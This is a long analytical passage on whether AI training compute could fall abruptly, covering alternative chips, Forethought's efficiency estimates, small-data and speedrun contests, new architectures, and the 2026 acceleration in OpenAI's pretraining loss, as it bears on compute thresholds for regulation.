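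Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, whose neurons communicate in brief spikes. The chips' artificial neurons send signals only when triggered, and inactive parts of the chip use little energy. In 2025, researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Loihi 2, Intel's research chip, and reported that it used about half as much energy as a comparable model on a small Nvidia processor. That saving is modest, and the leading models are hundreds of times larger. Large language models keep most of their units active, which removes much of the chips' advantage. Developers also usually train networks for neuromorphic chips on ordinary processors. Manufacturers could make neuromorphic chips in existing factories, but they have little reason to do so until there are competitive models to run on them.

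Photonic chips calculate with light, which avoids the energy lost in charging wires. Lightmatter, an American company, described a photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025 that ran several standard AI models, including the language model BERT. The processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. An H100 is rated at 1.4 trillion per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The photonic processor was less efficient than this chip, which is three years older, largely because it still needed electronics for memory and for converting signals. Optical components are also far larger than transistors. Light is already more useful for communication between chips, and Nvidia has a network switch with built-in optics in full production. Optical links can make large training runs cheaper,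 but they don't reduce the energy used for arithmetic.

Reversible computing recovers the energy that ordinary circuits lose when they switch. Charging a wire more slowly wastes proportionally less energy, so a circuit that runs ten times slower can lose a tenth as much per operation. Reversible chips do ordinary digital arithmetic, so in principle they could both train and run any model. Vaire Computing, a start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in a small arithmetic circuit. Cost is a larger obstacle than physics, because at the H100's prices a buyer would need $300,000 worth of slow chips, ten in all, to match one ordinary chip and save $2,700 of electricity. For reversible chips to save money, they would have to become much cheaper to make, or electricity much more expensive.

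Thermodynamic computing uses the random electrical noise that other chips have to suppress. Its circuits settle into random states with probabilities that the programmer sets, which is useful for models that generate images or text by sampling. Extropic, an American start-up, published simulations in 2025 suggesting that such a chip could match a conventional processor on a simple image task using one ten-thousandth of the energy. Nobody has measured a saving like that on a full-sized chip. Current language models use nearly all their energy to multiply matrices, not to generate random numbers, so developers would need a different kind of model to benefit.

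The last approach is to build one trained model into the chip. The model's parameters become part of the circuit, so the chip never has to fetch them, and multiplying by a fixed number takes simpler circuits. Taalas, a Canadian company, announced a chip in 2026 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company says the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user with a tenth of the power of existing systems. A Rubin chip that had to read 8 gigabytes of parameters for every token could generate at most 2,400 tokens a second. A chip with a built-in model can't train anything, and a customer who wants a better model has to buy new hardware. Leading models have far more than 8 billion parameters and would need many chips each. The approach makes most sense for a model that people will use heavily for years.

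In the NUS lecture, Dally dismissed computing without silicon as not yet competitive. Nvidia has an interest in that view, but the measurements so far largely support it. The large savings claimed for the alternatives either come from simulations or apply only to running models, not training them. In the next few years, the alternatives are therefore more likely to lower the cost of inference than the cost of training.

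### How abruptly could hardware improve?

A completely new chip takes years to reach the market. Dally estimates that designing one takes 3,000 person-years. The designer then needs manufacturing capacity from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, and fast memory from one of three suppliers. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) discussed Nvidia's Rubin chip in March 2025, and volume production began in 2026. Even when the chips are ready, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A device that needed new materials or factories would take longer still.

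Sales can shift quickly to a new chip once production starts. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. But old chips remain useful. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, and developers continue to train frontier models on a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release.

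Suppose a chip ten times better per dollar went on sale, and its share of spending grew as quickly as Blackwell's did. Without it, the computing power of chips sold would continue to grow 2.5-fold a year. If nobody retired old chips, the world's total computing power would grow about tenfold in the first year instead of 2.5-fold. So a breakthrough could have a large effect within a year of reaching mass production, though that would be years after the design work began.

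Prices could change with less warning. Epoch AI estimates that Google gets about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from one of its own chips as Nvidia's customers get from the best Blackwell model. Part of the difference is Nvidia's profit, because Google pays close to manufacturing cost for its own chips. A price war could therefore cut the price of computing by perhaps half without any advance in engineering, although buyers would still have to wait for factories to make more chips.

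Only software can suddenly get more out of the chips already in data centres, and the possible gain is small. A training run that achieves 40% of its chips' top speed could become at most 2.5 times faster through better use of the same hardware. To get much more from those chips, developers would have to find a way to train with less arithmetic.

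## How much less computation could training need?

Forethought, a research nonprofit, has estimated that AI software could become about 12 orders of magnitude (a trillion times) more efficient before reaching its limits. Only a small part of that estimate is well supported. Matching the efficiency of human learning would reduce the computation needed for a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP by about a hundredfold. The case for larger savings rests mostly on guesses, and the new architectures researchers have tested usually save much less than a hundredfold.

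### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough research note, begins by comparing a future model with a person. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. For the model, Forethought chose GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. Assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2, its training would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP in the finished model were as useful as one in the brain, then

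10²⁹ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁵

The model's training would therefore be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Forethought argued that better data and algorithms could improve on the brain by another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought's companion paper, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, gives 13.

10²⁹ FLOP was a very high starting point. That much computation would cost about $70 billion at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, and would take 100,000 H100 chips about 80 years. Five months later, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI that could fully automate AI research. It put the efficiency gap to human learning at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude and the total headroom, meaning how far efficiency could still rise before meeting a limit,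 at 6 to 16.

A starting point of 10²⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 passed in 2025, makes the gap smaller again:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10²

This gap of two orders of magnitude is a simple recalculation that Forethought has not published. It is close to the 160-fold difference between the computation in a training run and in twenty years of a brain's activity. Developers seldom disclose their training compute, and the newest models may have used several times more. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap would be three orders of magnitude, but only because developers had used more compute, not because anyone had discovered new room for improvement.

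The calculation also assumes that the model and the person are equally capable. The true gap is less than a hundredfold if part of the 10²⁶ FLOP goes toward the models' wider knowledge, and more if people still have important abilities that the models lack. The estimate of the brain's computing speed could also be off by about a hundredfold in either direction, so matching the brain's learning efficiency might reduce training computation by almost nothing or by as much as 10,000-fold.

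### Could a computer learn better than a brain?

Forethought's August paper lists seven ways in which AI might improve on human learning, with a rough factor for each:

| Possible improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Fewer physical constraints than a brain | 3–100× |
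| Extending the differences between more and less able people | 3–10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10× |

Multiplied together, the low figures give about 7,000 (4 orders of magnitude) and the high ones about 10¹⁴ (14 orders). Forethought lowered the top of the range to 10 orders because 14 seemed extreme and some of the factors might overlap.

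The first factor is the largest. Under the Chinchilla rule, a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each parameter. Forethought assumes that a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses and takes in one piece of data a second. Over thirty years, that is about 10⁹ pieces of data, or one for every 100,000 synapses. If brains followed the same rule, a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain while using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation.

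The formula that DeepMind's Chinchilla team published in 2022 makes it possible to check this. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

With N = 10¹⁴ and D = 10⁹, the loss is about 2.94. The model that needs the least computation to reach the same loss would have about 250 million parameters and train on 8 billion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the brain, about 47,000 times as many, so Forethought's arithmetic is correct. But a language model of that size is only about twice as large as the one in the NanoGPT speedrun and has trouble writing a coherent page. The formula gives an educated adult the same loss as such a model, so it probably doesn't apply to brains.

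The assumption of one piece of data a second is also doubtful. By the earlier estimate, one eye could deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits in twenty years, or several bits for every synapse. If so, brains aren't short of data, and the first factor could be close to 1.

Some of the other factors are more plausible. A developer could devote a model's entire training to studying AI, while a human researcher spends at most about eight hours a day on it. Better teaching material also helps, though measured gains are near the bottom of Forethought's range. Gundlach suspects that using better text, but the same amount of it, made training 2 to 4 times more efficient in recent attempts to reproduce GPT-2 than in the original.

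The case for algorithms better than the brain's is mostly theoretical. Computers can use the same parameters in several parts of a network and adjust all of them in response to one error, whereas a synapse changes in response to nearby signals. But chips have constraints too, especially the time and energy needed to move data, and evolution had time to fit the brain's learning methods to its hardware. Forethought guesses that doubling a brain's computation would add about 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in computation. That extends the IQ scale far beyond anyone psychologists have tested. Copies of a trained model might be more capable as a team if they communicate, but this wouldn't reduce the FLOP needed to train the model.

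Without the first and last factors, the range is still about 240-fold to 90-million-fold, and the remaining five factors overlap. In comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the author agreed that this estimate is far more uncertain than the published simulation assumed. The author thought a week of research and interviews could improve it substantially.

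A more basic limitation for anyone setting a compute threshold is that Forethought's further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describe how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, not how far compute could fall at the same capability. Forethought says in a footnote that compute could have much less room to fall, because reductions eventually meet hard limits. A trillionfold improvement at fixed compute therefore doesn't imply that anyone could train today's leading models with 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 performs in less than a second.

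Past gains give little support to the larger figures. According to Forethought, Epoch AI found that training efficiency for models at the level of GPT-2 improved about 100-fold in three years, and found no example of a much larger gain over any period.

### Learning from fewer words

A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. (The earlier figure of 700 million words in twenty years assumed eight hours of speech every day.) Language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model that learned as much from a ten-thousandth of the text would need a ten-thousandth of the computation, provided it didn't have to read that text many times.

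In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers try to close this gap by training models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese in 2026 (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The standard rules allow ten passes over the text and set no limit on FLOP (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026).

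Models with a child's supply of words learn a good deal of grammar and very little else. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) followed the 2026 rules to train models that learn how to split words into pieces, instead of using a fixed method. These are results for the 100-million-word track, in percent:

| Test | Random guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
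| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| Average of six tests | 42.9 | 50.6 | 53.7 |

A ten-year-old can easily keep track of which box a toy is in, but the GPT-2 baseline did worse than chance on a test of that skill. Children also see and handle toys, so the scores don't show how much of their advantage comes from a better learning method and how much from richer experience.

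Winning entries have often changed what the model must predict. The best system in the 2025 track for 10 million words adjusted which words it hid from the model as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team had its model predict the pronunciation of Chinese text as well as the text itself. Such changes help the model learn more from each sentence, but they refine known methods.

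Another contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, gives competitors 100 million tokens and unlimited computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used it to test a way of training many related models on the same text. Each training run saves a copy of the model every two passes through the text, then makes larger adjustments so that the next copy develops differently. Later copies also learn from the previous copy's predictions. At the end, a program assigns each copy a weight and combines their predictions.

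With 960 passes in total, the combined models matched the loss that an ordinary reference model would reach with 1.29 billion different tokens. This used 12.9 times less data but took a lot of computation. The table converts the experiment's losses into equivalent amounts of fresh text. The four-pass row shows ordinary training of one model.

| Passes over 100 million tokens | Tokens processed | Fresh tokens for the same loss | Tokens processed per fresh token |
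|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 billion | 0.4 billion | 1 |
| 256 | 25.6 billion | 1.2 billion | 21 |
| 960 | 96 billion | 1.29 billion | 75 |

Training on a text four times was about as good as training on four times as much text once. After that, each repetition helped less. Going from 256 passes to 960 nearly quadrupled the computation but raised the data saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold. The total computation was higher than the last column suggests, because the models ran ten of their thirty layers five times for every token. Making one prediction also requires running many models, although developers might be able to distil them into one.

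So the main methods for learning from less text currently use more FLOP. A developer who applied them at large scale would be more likely to cross a compute threshold. These methods matter most for subjects with little existing text, where a developer can't buy more data.

### Contests to train a small model faster

The NanoGPT speedrun is better evidence about savings in computation, because contestants get as much text as they need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over those records, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31, almost entirely because training took fewer operations.

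Most of the 31-fold gain came from catching up with existing methods. METR attributed 6.7× to ideas taken directly from published papers or software, 3.0× to adaptations of existing work and only 1.6× to inventions made in the contest. A leading developer would already have been using many of the borrowed ideas, so it couldn't make the same gain. The contest has produced some useful inventions, though, such as Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

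The contestants show little sign yet of running out of improvements. In a second study, METR (2026) interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers implied that a further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, worth $2,400. The size of the typical improvement and the effort behind it had stayed roughly steady since early 2025. If that continued, making the program another ten times faster would take about 230 such steps and $550,000 of labour. METR stresses that its cost estimates are very rough, and improvements usually get harder to find.

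A narrower contest allows changes only to the optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters. The human record is 2,600 training steps, 21% fewer than the starting program's 3,290. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several recent AI models work on the problem without internet access. Some closed much of the gap to the human record, but none found a fundamentally new method.

Gundlach thinks that the FLOP needed for such models could fall by several more orders of magnitude, especially if researchers can make large changes to the architecture. The speedrun's improvements so far worked about as well on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on the usual one with 124 million. But even the larger model takes several hundred thousand times less computation to train than a frontier model, so we can't tell from the contest how much computation a leading developer would save.

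### Alternative architectures

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the standard transformer, or for the way it generates text. A design that changed how training compute grows with capability could greatly reduce the computation training needs. Most of the proposals instead reduce the computation needed to run a model, or the amount of data or memory it needs.

| Design | Measured effect on training compute | Largest scale discussed here | Did the saving persist? |
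|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About 4× to 20× less | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Apparently, though no exact comparison exists |
| State-space hybrid | About 1.16× less in one careful comparison | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Quality did, but the main saving is in inference |
| Diffusion | From no saving to 16× more | 10²³ FLOP | No saving to preserve |
| Small recursive model | No general saving measured | About 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Untested on broad language tasks |

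#### Mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the model can store what it learns in a very large number of parameters while using only a fraction of them at a time. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) reported reaching the same loss as a dense model up to seven times faster on the same hardware. The speed-up was about four times when compared with the paper's largest dense model. The studies cited in Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms instead found gains of 7× and 20× that grew with compute.

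DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and had similar scores on many tests. DeepSeek's better data and other improvements account for some of that 11-fold difference, but the comparison suggests that sparse models still save computation at large scale. Since many leading developers already use the sparse design, they can't get the same saving again. They could make models sparser, but every parameter must be stored in memory, so limited chip memory restricts how far this can go.

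#### State-space and hybrid models

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, an operation called attention, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, as the older LSTM did. Newer state-space models such as Mamba (2023) can process a whole text in parallel during training, which the LSTM could not.

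The possible saving in training depends on how much of the arithmetic goes into attention. For a standard transformer, the comparisons add roughly

text length ÷ (12 × width of the model)

to the rest of the computation, where the width is how many numbers represent each token. With 8,000 tokens and a width of 8,000, this comes to about 8%. Removing attention completely would therefore save very little. With 128,000 tokens, the comparisons take more than half the total, but developers usually do most of pretraining on shorter texts.

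Waleffe and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models were worse than transformers at copying from earlier text, because they keep only a fixed-size summary of it, which can't hold every detail. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points, and the researchers predicted that it could generate text up to eight times faster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports that a different hybrid used training computation about 1.16 times as efficiently.

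Nvidia has since trained a hybrid with 56 billion parameters, Nemotron-H, on 20 trillion tokens, using about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It matched transformers of similar size and ran up to three times faster. Hybrids therefore work at scale, but they mainly let the same chips serve more users or handle longer texts.

#### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models generate one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and fills in several in each round. During training, it learns to restore tokens hidden at random.

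This makes generation faster but training harder, because the model has to predict words from many different combinations of surrounding text. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie and colleagues (2024) found that a masked diffusion model needed about 16 times as much computation as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. The gap was smaller on practical tests. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. When trained with up to 10²³ FLOP, the paper's diffusion models had test scores comparable to those of ordinary models trained on the same data.

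Diffusion does help when text is scarce, because hiding different words on each pass gives the model a partly new task. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that diffusion models kept learning from repeated data for about 100 passes, compared with about four for ordinary autoregressive models. Diffusion-style systems were also among the strong entries in the 2025 BabyLM Challenge. As in the Slowrun, diffusion uses more computation to make up for limited data.

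#### Small recursive models

The most striking efficiency claims concern very small networks that apply the same layers repeatedly to improve an answer. Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which has 27 million parameters. One part updates quickly and another slowly, imitating brain processes that run at different speeds. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids, the researchers reported a score of 40%, higher than several much larger language models of the time.

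ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then investigated the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about 5 percentage points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered more, with the first extra round adding 13 points.

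Much of the score also came from training on the examples supplied with the test puzzles. When trained on those examples alone, the model still reached 31%, compared with 41% for the full version on the same public set. The model had mostly learned to solve those particular puzzles. It couldn't attempt a new one without more training, and it couldn't converse or write code.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design further. Its Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Training took about three days on four H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that would be about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for an ordinary model of the same size to train on 10 trillion tokens. The model reuses its parameters many times, which saves memory but still takes a lot of arithmetic.

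Recursive models suggest that a narrow reasoning skill may need neither a large network nor broad knowledge. If a dangerous skill resembled the puzzles these models solve, with many examples and answers that a program could check, a specialised model might learn it using far less computation than any current threshold. Nobody has shown that the same approach can produce a general language model with so little computation. Recursive models are also not the brain-like learning systems that Steven Byrnes expects to replace language models.

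### What sets a lower limit?

Any training run must perform at least the operations needed to use its data. Forethought notes, for example, that nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses for one forward pass, which predicts a single token. This limit is so low that it matters little for practical training. Two other constraints probably apply long before training reaches it.

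The first is the amount of information a model must store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they could recall. The models stored at most about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimated is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain.

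A rough minimum for training follows from this. Suppose each token supplies about 3 bits that a good model couldn't have predicted. A text containing 14 billion bits then has about 4.7 billion tokens, and reading it once takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (4.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 500,000 times less than 10²⁶. But the models in the experiment needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store knowledge that densely, which would raise the total to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A better learning method could remove the difference between the two figures.

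Different designs or narrower uses could lower this minimum. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a model that can search a database doesn't need to memorise everything in it. A specialised model also needs less knowledge. With a tenth of the facts, it needs a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens, so the computation falls a hundredfold. However, the minimum covers only knowing facts, and nobody has a comparable measurement for reasoning with them.

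The second constraint applies to skills that no existing text teaches. A model has to acquire these by trial and error, and if the only feedback is success or failure, each attempt supplies at most one bit of information. For a model with N active parameters that writes T tokens per attempt and succeeds with probability p, the average computation for one success is

2 × N × T ÷ p

A model with 7 billion active parameters that uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per success. A skill that took 100,000 such successes to learn would require 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the computation used to update the model. In practice, the amount falls as the model succeeds more often, and partial credit and good examples reduce it further. For skills that depend on laboratory work or on other people, waiting for each result may be a greater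 obstacle than computation.

Trial and error mainly increases the computation needed to learn a skill for the first time. Once one model has found successful solutions, a developer can train another on them directly, as in distillation, and skip most of the failed attempts. A later developer may therefore have to meet only the storage requirement. Even the higher of the two storage figures, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is 50 times lower than the European threshold and 500 times lower than the American one.

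## Could a large gain arrive suddenly?

A tenfold gain in training efficiency could plausibly arrive faster than most governments could respond. In 2026, OpenAI's base models began improving about seven times faster than before, though better algorithms were probably only part of the reason. Nobody has recorded a gain of a hundredfold or more within a few months. A gain that large and fast would probably require a method whose advantage grows steeply with the size of the training run, or a new kind of learning.

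### How fast is too fast?

For oversight, a gain is sudden if developers can use it before the authorities can amend a rule or find the computers involved. Whether a gain is sudden therefore depends partly on how quickly the authorities can act. A compute threshold stops covering a dangerous capability if the compute needed to train it falls below the threshold before the regulator notices the trend and changes the rule. The table shows how far that compute requirement would fall while a regulator responds, if efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from loss, or tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's guess for capability. The response times are also guesses: one month for an emergency export rule, nine months for a European amendment, including drafting, and two years for a new statute.

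| Time needed to respond | Fall in compute at 2.8× a year | Fall in compute at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 9 months | 2.2× | 5.6× |
| 2 years | 7.8× | 100× |

Ordinary progress can therefore move faster than a legislature. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when lawmakers start drafting would need 10²⁴ when the law takes effect two years later. The European Commission could roughly keep up with that trend, but not with a tenfold gain that developers could use within weeks.

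For chip control to work, inspectors have to find a hidden cluster before it finishes training. A tenfold gain in efficiency would shorten a 90-day run on the same chips to nine days.

Regulators may also learn of a gain late, because developers seldom publish their best methods. OpenAI's models began improving faster around February 2026, but outsiders could not see this in the company's loss data until November. That nine-month delay is as long as the entire European amendment process in the table.

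### OpenAI's loss data

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures on 22 November. In his post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so developers should compare how well their models predict. He accepted that the figures would help OpenAI's competitors but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

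The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives some probability, p, to "chocolate" coming next. Repeating this for every token in the test gives

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

OpenAI tested its base models, before any reinforcement learning, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave 60% would score 0.51.

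Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) analysed data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 for the nonprofit METR. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

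By those lines, the loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break and by no more than 0.09 in the roughly four years before it. How much faster it fell after the break depends on how one draws the lines through so few points. METR estimates four to ten times faster, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

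A straight line also leaves out some of the early history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, whose loss was about as low as GPT-5.5's in 2026. So the first part of the 2026 improvement only returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model.

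Outsiders can't convert the fall in loss into a gain in effective compute, because they don't know how much of the remaining loss a better model could remove. Gundlach and colleagues found that the removable part of a transformer's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.093). If that exponent applied to OpenAI's models, and R was the removable loss in February, then a fall of 0.117 in nine months would require effective compute to grow by a factor of

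[R ÷ (R − 0.117)]^(1/0.093)

| Removable loss in February 2026 | Growth in effective compute in nine months |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4× |
| 0.5 | 18× |
| 0.3 | 200× |

The exponent comes from very small models trained on ordinary text, so these figures only illustrate the uncertainty. Effective compute also includes the extra FLOP from OpenAI's larger training runs. An 18-fold gain might come from a tenfold increase in FLOP and a less than twofold improvement in methods, or the reverse.

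### Why did the loss start falling faster?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining and caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. In gw's account, the company solved those problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. About five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for overlapping runs of three or four months each.

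gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. If it is right, the best guide to OpenAI's underlying speed is the average over the whole period since 2022, about 0.045 a year. That is twice the early rate but less than a third of the recent one.

Changes in the training data could also have contributed. Adding more code to the training mix makes a model better at predicting code, even if it improves little at anything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that may produce future gains.

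The test may exaggerate the bend. OpenAI moved to a new tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the switch could have hidden some of the early progress and made the later progress look faster. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

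Better algorithms remain a real possibility, and gw's account includes two years' worth of them. Further data could show how much each cause contributed:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Lower loss from the same training compute | Results of old and new methods at several equal budgets |
| More compute | Loss falls in step with larger runs | Training FLOP for each model |
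| More or better code in training | Code improves more than other text | Loss on several kinds of unseen text |
| Features of the test | The bend shrinks or disappears on another sample | A larger test, scored per character instead of per token |

The training FLOP would be the most useful of these. Raschka asked for the same chart with FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would show whether newer models get more out of each operation. OpenAI hasn't published it.

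### Anthropic's curve and the capability scores

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post by its chief science officer. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that, on METR's reading of the curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

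We would expect this if much of OpenAI's bend came from catching up after falling behind. The possible faster fall at Anthropic suggests that there may also have been a broader cause, such as larger clusters becoming available or better methods spreading between laboratories. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of their changes can't be compared.

Techkoll reports that capability scores did not accelerate when OpenAI's loss did, either on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, or on METR's own index. Researchers at METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use a long answer as well as in how well they predict the next token. Progress in using long answers can raise test scores while loss barely moves.

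*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have gained mainly from reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025 and from pretraining in 2026, which could keep the combined trend steady.

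The arrival of reasoning models is also the best recent precedent for an abrupt change in capability. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around that time on three of four measures. Within a few months, developers had increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to reason in writing, so nobody can attribute the acceleration to any one of these changes. Progress continued at its old rate on the fourth measure, a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers had not aimed their new training at such conditions.

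A future jump might be harder to see. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), found that the skills useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### A method that pays off only in large runs

A scale-dependent method could produce a much larger jump than anything in OpenAI's data. Suppose the removable loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger. The factor by which the new method multiplies effective compute then grows with the size of the run:

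gain ∝ C^(β/α − 1)

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the gain grows in proportion to C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

If a successor to the transformer were better by the same proportion, and the two designs performed equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new design would perform like a transformer run about 500 times larger. A developer who only wanted to match a 10²⁶ FLOP transformer would need about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 90 times less.

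The transformer's advantage arrived gradually because developers had to buy the chips to exploit it. By 2026 the largest developers already had enormous clusters, so they could apply a new method at full scale in their next training run and get the whole gain at once.

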